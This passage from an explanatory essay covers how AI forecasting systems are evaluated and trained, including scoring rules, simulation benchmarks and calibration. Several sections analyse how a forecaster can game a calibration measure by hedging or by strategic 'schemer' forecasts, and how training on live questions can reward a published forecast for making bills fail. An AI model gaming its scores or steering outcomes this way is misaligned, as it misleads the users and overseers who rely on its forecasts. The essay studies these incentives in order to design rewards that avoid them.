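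Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on ten questions about events a few weeks away, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to a prize for good Brier scores, a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, or a prize drawn by lot. The groups' median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, on a scale where lower is better. Matching the panel worked about as well as being scored on outcomes, though it did slightly worse on a second measure that used the whole range of each forecast. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of such methods, calls the results very promising but notes that this wasn't quite reciprocal scoring, because the experts weren't trying to match the participants' answers in return.

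A second study used the real procedure. In August 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how many American lives would be saved by each of 13 policies, including a mask mandate and a three-week stay-at-home order. The teams' rankings of the policies for that year had a correlation of 0.83. Nobody will ever know the policies' true effects, but the forecasters also estimated total deaths, a question that did resolve.

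| Year | Median forecast | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | Just under 379,000 |
| 2021 | 110,212 | Just under 317,000 by September 29 |

The teams could agree about policies while the forecasters as a group badly underestimated the pandemic. Their ranking of the policies may still have been right, since an error in the total can affect every policy alike. The agreement shows that another team of similar people would probably rank the policies similarly, which is useful but far from enough to show that the ranking is correct.

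A tournament on existential risk used people's skill at predicting others' forecasts to identify whom to trust. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters in the top fifth at this skill put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the better predictors understood their opponents' arguments better. But people often assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose own opinion is close to the typical one has an advantage at predicting others, and that advantage alone could explain the result.

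### Playing the same history again

Counterfactual questions have answers in a computer game, because a player can load a saved game, change one thing and play on. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. The forecaster reads a report on the first 60 turns and answers questions about later ones, such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities on turn 240. Software then plays the game to the end, which settles every question.

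For causal questions, the researchers copied the saved game, switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury, and let the altered game run. Nine models forecast the altered games with and without being told about the change. Being told improved every model's forecasts on average, but only a little.

In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 on questions with a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was a real change to a republic, its score was 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. So the model's errors came from misjudging what the change would do, not from the conditional wording. Lee and colleagues describe these experiments as demonstrations, and stronger models have appeared since.

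Most of the benchmark compares each forecast with a single continuation of the game. In June 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed replaying the same position many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often the event happens. With 100 replays, the 95% margin of error on that frequency is at most about 10 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 1 point. A single forecast could then be checked against a measured frequency, which isn't possible for a real election because it happens only once.

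But the number would depend on the saved game, and the forecaster sees only the report. The right forecast would be an average over all the hidden states that fit the report, as with the memos in ProbabilityBench.

*From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) applies the idea to simulated shops. A model predicts sales at the prices the shop actually charged, then at prices it might have charged. The simulator keeps every hidden influence on demand the same in both cases, so it can compute exactly how much of each product would have sold at the other price.

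These worlds supply the missing outcomes, but they are much simpler than ours. Freeciv's rules are fixed, and its rule-based computer opponents don't adapt as people would. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between Brier scores in Freeciv and on ForecastBench's real-world questions was 0.43. It was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and only 0.17 for those 150 turns ahead. Overall, the Freeciv scores correlated about as strongly (0.48) with a general index of AI capability, so they may mostly reflect general ability.

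### Relying on a record from other questions

Most people who ask an AI system about the distant future will trust it if it has done well on questions that resolved. They are assuming that, among the questions to which the system gives 70%, the share whose true answer is yes is about the same whether or not anyone ever learns the answer. A good record on elections a month away doesn't establish this for questions about laws in the next century.

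An evaluator can support the assumption by testing whether calibration carries over between different kinds of questions that do resolve. If calibration on one-month questions predicts calibration on one-year questions, and both predict it on three-year questions, extending the pattern to ten years is reasonable, though a hundred years is still far beyond the tested range. For causal claims, the system could forecast the results of randomized trials before anyone publishes them. For contested terms, it could forecast how a panel will rule under several stated definitions, which at least shows how much depends on the definition.

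The rehearsals so far aren't encouraging. In Freeciv, forecasters also gave a value that they thought a civilization's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found, in an analysis that Lee and colleagues reproduce, that the treasury fell below that value about half the time in forecasts 180 to 210 turns ahead. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

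Long-range rehearsals also take years, and today's AI systems have no ten-year record. Asking them to forecast 2026 from the facts of 2016 doesn't work, because their training data covers what happened in between.

We can sometimes break a distant question into parts that are easier to check. Our law can be in force in 2126 only if the bill passes. If a system gives the bill a 70% chance of passing and a law of this kind a 30% chance of lasting a century, it should give the law a 21% chance of being in force in 2126. The vote will be a small test of the first number, and the fate of laws from the 1920s is some evidence about the second. We still need an assumption, but it is now the narrower one that laws will last about as long as they used to.

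Evaluators can't run a similar test on whether the law is just. Moral questions that people once disputed and now agree on, such as whether slavery is wrong, are a poor substitute because a model's training data already includes the modern answers. Even without that problem, the test would measure how well the model predicts which view will win, which is different from knowing which view is right.

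### Declining to give a number

Perhaps a system should sometimes refuse to give a probability. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi gives probabilities for rain, hyperinflation and the arrival of advanced AI, assuming an ordinary material world outside any simulation. He won't give one for whether we live in a simulation or whether Jesus rose from the dead, because those questions are about that assumption. He asks instead which bet is on offer or which action someone has to choose.

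You can sometimes make a decision without estimating the probability of a claim that will never be resolved. Suppose saving for retirement is worth 100 units outside a simulation and nothing you do matters inside one. If *s* is the probability that you are in a simulation, saving is worth 100(1 − *s*), which is positive whether *s* is 1% or 90%, so saving is worthwhile in either case.

A reader commenting on the essay uses the same fact to argue against abandoning probabilities, since ordinary expected-value reasoning already gives worlds where nothing matters no influence on the decision. That seems fair, but it doesn't settle what number an AI system should give a user who asks about the simulation. Asking what the user has to decide will often be more helpful than answering 12%.

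Defenders of imprecise probabilities argue that weak evidence may support a range of probabilities but no single number. A system might give the probability of our law being in force in 2060 as 20% to 60%. On a common interpretation, it would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the law is in force then, sell one for 60 cents or more, and do neither at prices in between. The range distinguishes this case from a fair coin, where the evidence supports 50% quite precisely.

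The usual reply is that people still have to act. Matolcsi thinks there must always be some odds at which a person is indifferent between the two sides of a bet. Suppose a company can spend $30 million on a factory that will bring in $100 million if the law is still in force in 2060 and nothing otherwise. Ignoring interest and risk, building makes sense only if the probability is at least 30%, and declining only if it is at most 30%. The company still has to choose, even if it calls the probability imprecise.

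Using a range cautiously can also mean missing a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone offers the system a ticket that pays $1 if the law is in force and another that pays $1 if it isn't, for 45 cents each. At the lowest values its range allows, the first ticket is worth 20 cents and the second 40, so the system refuses both if it considers them separately. Buying both would have guaranteed a profit of 10 cents. A defender can answer that the system should consider the offers together, since the pair is worth $1 at every probability in the range. This works if the system knows both offers are coming.

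The reply about decisions is correct, but it doesn't justify an exact number. Building the factory implies a probability of at least 30%, which could be 31% or 95%. The range is still useful to the company. If the factory cost $10 million, every probability in the range would justify building it, and if it cost $70 million, none would. At $30 million, the range shows that the evidence doesn't settle the decision and someone will have to use judgment. The system must keep its ranges reasonably narrow for this to help, because a range from 0% to 100% is always correct but gives the company no information.

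Decisions reveal even less about the probabilities people assign to moral claims. Suppose a legislator votes to repeal the law because it may be unjust. If she thinks keeping an unjust law is nine times as bad as repealing a just one, her vote implies that she assigns at least a 10% probability to the law being unjust. If she thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, it implies at least 50%. Her colleagues can't infer her probability from her vote without knowing how she weighs the mistakes, and they may disagree about how to weigh them as much as about whether the law is just.

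## Training AI systems to state probabilities

Developers also use scores to train forecasters, usually through reinforcement learning on questions whose outcomes are already known. They give a language model a question and some news from before the event, and the model generates reasoning and a probability. A program scores the forecast against the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring forecasts more likely.

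### What a proper score teaches

Suppose the model can't tell *n* of its training questions apart, so it gives them all the same probability *q*, and *k* of them resolved yes. Its total Brier penalty on these questions is

*k*(1 − *q*)² + (*n* − *k*)*q*² = *n*(*q* − *k*/*n*)² + *k*(*n* − *k*)/*n*.

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so the best forecast is *k*/*n*, the share of these questions that resolved yes. The same forecast is best under every other strictly proper score, because the score's average over the *n* questions equals its expected value for an event with probability *k*/*n*.

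A fully trained model therefore gives a question 70% when 70% of the training questions that looked like it resolved yes. The number depends on what the model can distinguish. In an earlier example, 90 of 100 government bills passed and 50 of 100 bills from individual legislators did. A model that can tell the two kinds apart learns to give 90% for government bills and 50% for the others, while one that can't learns to give 70% for all of them. The number also depends on the question set. If there were 300 bills from individual legislators instead of 100, with the same pass rates, the model that can't tell them apart would learn 60%.

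None of these figures estimates a physical chance. The derivation uses only recorded outcomes, so it holds even if everything was determined in advance.

A model that recognized every training question would learn to give only 0% or 100%, like the predictor that memorized its list of patients. Hints in the questions have a similar effect. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had language models write training questions from news articles, and more than 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer. Leaving the hints in made their model worse at forecasting.

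### Five proper rewards

In theory, training with any strictly proper score should produce the same forecasts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 news questions with five different rewards. The table below shows the results on 965 other questions and adds a constant forecast for comparison. Lower is better in every column.

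| Reward | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 |
| Log loss | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 |
| Score with most weight on low thresholds | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 |
| Score with most weight near 50% | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 |
| Always saying 27% | 0.204 | 0.598 | 0.015 |

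The theory describes the best possible forecasts, which a model may not reach in 200 training steps. Until it does, the choice of score affects which errors training corrects first. Training with the score that puts most of its weight on thresholds near 50% left the most calibration error, perhaps because that score hardly penalizes errors elsewhere. But most of the rewards were used in only one training run, and when Turtel and colleagues repeated the log loss and Brier runs, the small differences in overall performance varied from run to run.

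The training algorithm can also distort the incentives that a proper score creates. Group relative policy optimization, a common algorithm, has the model answer each question several times, then reinforces answers that score above the group's average and discourages the rest. The standard version divides each answer's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In this invented example, the model gives four forecasts for a kind of event that happens 70% of the time, and the reward is minus the Brier penalty.

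| Forecast | Difference if the event happens | Difference if it doesn't | Average difference | Average after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Without the division, 70% does best on average, as it should, but with it, 90% does best. The scores vary three times as much when the event doesn't happen, so dividing shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it. Turtel and colleagues leave out the division for this kind of reason. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents mainly on the Brier score, points out a smaller problem with log loss. Developers often set a minimum probability to avoid infinite penalties, and the score is then no longer exactly proper.

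The table also shows that on any single question, the algorithm reinforces the forecast that gave the highest probability to what happened, along with the reasoning behind it. Good reasoning is reinforced more than bad reasoning only on average, over many questions. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), warns that this kind of training can teach models to rationalize outcomes.

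### Why calibration is a bad reward

A forecaster that always says 27%, the share of training questions that resolved yes, has the lowest calibration error in the table of rewards but the worst Brier score. A model trained to minimize calibration error could therefore learn to answer 27% to every question.

A forecaster can have an incentive to hide information even when it makes only two forecasts. Suppose it believes that two independent events have probabilities of 30% and 70%. If it reports those probabilities, each forecast forms its own group, and the expected squared calibration error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it reports 50% for both, the two events form one group. There is a 58% chance that exactly one event happens, which makes the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency zero. Otherwise the gap is 50 percentage points, so the expected squared error is 0.42 × 0.5² = 0.105,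 half what it was with the honest forecasts.

| Forecasts | Expected squared calibration error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.42 × 0.25 = 0.105 | 0.25 |

Hedging halves the calibration error but makes the forecasts worse. With 100 events of each kind, the calibration error is a hundred times smaller with or without hedging, but hedging still halves it. The incentive to hedge is therefore strongest in small samples, such as the small batches that training algorithms use.

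The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld made this argument about human forecasters in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985). He calls a short-run calibration score improper because it gives forecasters an incentive to act as if they had ignored some of their evidence. They can score better by reporting the frequency in a larger reference class, which is easier to predict. In the example, it is safer to say that about half of the two events will happen than to say anything about either one. Seidenfeld also thought that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster to another when both get feedback, since each is almost certain of being calibrated.

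Computer scientists have recently looked for calibration measures without this flaw. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the probabilities can't score much better by reporting anything else. They describe a sequence of outcomes in blocks of three. In terms of rain, a fair coin decides whether the first day of each block is wet, the second is always dry and the third is always wet.

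For the three days in each block, an honest forecaster gives a 50%, 0% and 100% chance of a wet day. Over 100 blocks, the number of wet days among its 50% forecasts will typically differ from 50 by about 4. A schemer can avoid this error by making a second 50% forecast in each block. If the first day is wet, it says 50% for the second day, which it knows will be dry. If the first day is dry, it says 50% for the third, which it knows will be wet. Exactly one of the two days given 50% is then wet in every block, so the schemer's calibration error is zero, but its Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

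Haghtalab and colleagues found such an opportunity in every existing calibration measure they examined. Proper scores are truthful, but they don't go to zero even when a forecaster correctly says 50% for a fair coin. Their own measure drops each forecast with probability one half, calculates a smoothed calibration error for the rest, and averages over all possible selections, so the schemer can't count on both an error and its correction being included. In the weather example, the honest forecaster and the schemer have the same expected error. In general, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant factor larger than the lowest that any strategy can achieve.

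This measure doesn't protect people who act on the forecasts, as U-calibration does by limiting every user's regret. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, prove that a measure can't always both encourage honest forecasts and protect these people if it also gives a low error to someone who correctly says 50% for coin tosses. The conflict arises because some users have sharp thresholds, so a tiny change in a forecast can reverse their decision. It mostly disappears if the events' probabilities contain a little random noise, and Qiao and Zhao construct a measure that does both in that case.

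For training, the simple solution is to reward a proper score and check calibration afterwards.

### What to train on

Outcomes aren't the only possible target. Each alternative comes with its own idea of a good forecast.

| Target | What makes a forecast good |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | It matches how often similar-looking questions resolve yes |
| Human forecasts | It agrees with what informed people think |
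| A calibrated reference model | It is compatible with the reference's frequencies |
| Consistency | It gives a trader no guaranteed profit |

**Outcomes.** Many questions have more than two possible answers. For these, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, in which the model gives an answer and its confidence *q* that the answer is right. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between *q* and that number. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is

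*p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model does best by choosing the most probable answer and reporting *q* = *p*. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this result holds only for a particular class of proper scores. With log loss instead of the squared difference, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31. The model could get zero by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

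In the experiments, ordinary training on right and wrong answers damaged calibration. The new reward improved it and kept accuracy high.

Chandak and colleagues tried the same reward on about 52,000 questions from the news, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. This may be because a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns only 0.0025 on average. They then added another point for each right answer, which raises that average to 0.0525 without changing the best *q*. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved. On 302 later questions, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is 15 times as large.

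**Human forecasts.** *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to correct the forecasts of larger ones. This Beta-Bernoulli calibrator takes a question and another model's forecast, and produces a curve over the event's possible probabilities. The average of the curve is the corrected forecast, and its width represents uncertainty about that forecast.

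A model can't learn how wide its curve should be from outcomes alone, because a narrow curve and a wide curve that both average 60% have the same log loss whether or not the event happens. So Dai and colleagues also train the curve to match the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus, or of prices over time on the prediction market Polymarket. They assume that each event has a true probability that nobody can observe, and treat human forecasts as noisy samples of it.

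The method doesn't need that assumption. If every event's true probability were 0 or 1, training on outcomes would still teach the same averages, and the curves would still show how much people disagreed or prices moved. That information is useful because the calibrator's forecasts were less accurate where its curves were wider.

Human forecasts added little to the calibrator's accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.146. The calibrator lowered this to 0.128 when trained on outcomes alone and to 0.125 when trained on human forecasts as well. Platt scaling, which fits two constants, lowered it to 0.129. A model trained to agree with people will also learn their shared mistakes, such as underestimating AI's progress in mathematics.

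Further training often makes a language model more capable but less calibrated than the base model it started from. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the weaker base model to correct the stronger one without knowing any outcomes. In the paper's example, the strong model gives half the cases a 10% probability and the other half 70%, for an average of 40%. The weak model gives every case 50%, and we assume that it is calibrated. Because their averages differ, the two models can't both be right about the overall frequency.

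Kong and colleagues move the strong model's forecasts by the smallest amount that removes the contradiction. With squared distance, the adjusted forecasts are 20% and 80%. If half the events happen, this lowers the Brier score by 0.01, however those events are divided between the two groups. But if only 40% happen, it raises the score by 0.01. The guarantee depends on the reference being calibrated on these questions, and knowing that requires outcomes or a good argument.

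The method also has nothing to correct when two forecasters could both be calibrated, as the sky and barometer forecasters were. Kong and colleagues tested it on exam questions, not forecasts. The method cut the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.200 to 0.029 on one exam, but only from 0.242 to 0.168 on another.

**Consistency.** Language models first learn by predicting text, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows how this can make them inconsistent. Suppose one author asserts a claim, another denies it, and they tend to write in different styles. If 70% of the text in one style comes from the author who asserts the claim, but only 30% of the text in the other does, a perfect predictor of text gives the claim 70% in one wording and 30% in the other. A trader can then buy a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 30 cents, sell it for 70 cents and keep the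 difference. Because the model can distinguish the styles, a proper score on text rewards it for using them.

Andrews and Sarkar suggest penalizing a model during training for any profit a trader could guarantee by betting at its stated probabilities, and Dragonevskiy tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In four runs, the typical profit from betting on a claim and its negation fell to 0.3 cents per dollar staked, compared with 33 cents after training without the penalty. But two of the four models gave probabilities that no longer tracked which claims were true. Dragonevskiy found that models collapsed either by giving 50% for everything or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

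Adding a Brier penalty on claims with known answers mostly solved this. Eight of ten runs met the stability standard set in advance, and one of the others barely missed it. The Brier penalty alone did not make the probabilities for different wordings of a claim more consistent, so the consistency penalty was still needed. Training for consistency seems useful when combined with training on known outcomes, but dangerous as a replacement for it.

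### Beyond the training questions

A proper scoring rule determines the best forecasts only for questions like those in the training set. Experiments on whether good calibration carries over to other questions have had mixed results.

Improvements in calibration sometimes carry over to other kinds of tasks. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports better calibration on tasks unlike those used in training, and Chandak and colleagues' forecasting model also became better calibrated on tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning. But training only on open-ended questions did not improve that model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 yes-or-no questions to the training set.

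Dai and colleagues tested that model (OpenForecaster-8B) and another outcome-trained model, Future-as-a-label-32B, on two sets of questions. Each cell in the table gives the calibration error before and after outcome training, in that order.

| Trained model | Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.164, 0.084 | 0.116, 0.093 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.111, 0.046 | 0.097, 0.159 |

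Training more than halved the second model's calibration error on Metaculus and Polymarket, but increased it by about two-thirds on Kalshi. Its Brier score on Kalshi also got worse, from 0.238 to 0.258. Platt scaling, fitted to Metaculus and Polymarket questions, made calibration worse on Kalshi too.

A difference in how often questions resolve yes may explain part of this. The share was 27% in Turtel and colleagues' training set, which they built by the same procedure as the second model's, and 40% in Nel's Kalshi sample. If the questions that resolve yes are similar in both sets, and so are those that resolve no, a user can correct for the difference by multiplying the forecast's odds by (0.40/0.60)/(0.27/0.73), or about 1.8, which turns a forecast of 70% into 81%. But the user has to know how often the new questions resolve yes, and the questions may differ in other ways.

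There is even less evidence for questions without outcomes. Chandak and colleagues asked their model about events up to 2028 and found that forecasting training had improved its score on arbitrage checks by 44%. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which proposes coherence penalties for training, cites this as a case of consistency improving without being trained for. That is a good sign, but Dragonevskiy's collapsed models were also consistent. Turtel and colleagues' training questions resolved within 7 to 90 days. Such training doesn't determine what a model should say about whether a law will survive until 2126, so its answer depends on how it happens to extrapolate from short-range questions.

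### Forecasts that change the outcome

So far, the forecast has had no effect on the event. Suppose instead that many legislators read an AI system's forecast of each bill's chance of passing, and the undecided ones like to be on the winning side. If the forecast is below 50%, they don't vote for the bill, and 20% of such bills pass. If it is 50% or more, they vote for it, and 80% pass.

| Published forecast | Share that pass | Calibration gap | Expected Brier score |
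|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 points | 0.16 |
| 70% | 80% | 10 points | 0.17 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 points | 0.16 |

Forecasts of 20% and 80% are both self-fulfilling, so a system that always says 20% will be perfectly calibrated, and so will one that always says 80%. Neither calibration nor the Brier score can be used to choose between them. Nor can the physical chance of passing, because it depends on which number the system publishes. If developers keep retraining the system on the results, it will settle near whichever value it started closer to, and the record will seem to confirm that value.

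Proper scores can also create a bad incentive when a forecast influences the event. The proof that they reward honesty treats the event's probability *p* as fixed, so the forecaster can't change the *p*(1 − *p*) term in its expected Brier score. If the forecast influences *p*, the forecaster can improve its score by making events more predictable. Suppose 80% of bills passed after a forecast of 80%, but only 5% passed after a low forecast. Saying 5% would then have a better expected Brier score than saying 80% (0.0475 compared with 0.16), so training would favor the forecast that causes more bills to fail.

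When a forecast influences the outcome, the best-scoring forecast may not be calibrated. Suppose a forecast of *q* makes the probability of passing 0.1 + 0.8*q*. Only a forecast of 50% matches the probability it produces, and its expected Brier score is 0.25. A forecast of 0% makes the probability 10%, but its expected score is 0.10, which is lower and therefore better.

Training on questions that resolved before the model saw them avoids this incentive, because the model can't affect the past. Training on live questions can create it if people act on the forecasts. Developers could restore the usual guarantee by keeping those forecasts private until the events are over. But a private forecast estimates how likely an event is if nobody sees the forecast, and publishing it can change that likelihood. For example, the system might correctly give a bill a 45% chance of passing if the forecast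 stays private, when publishing that number would reduce the chance to 20%.
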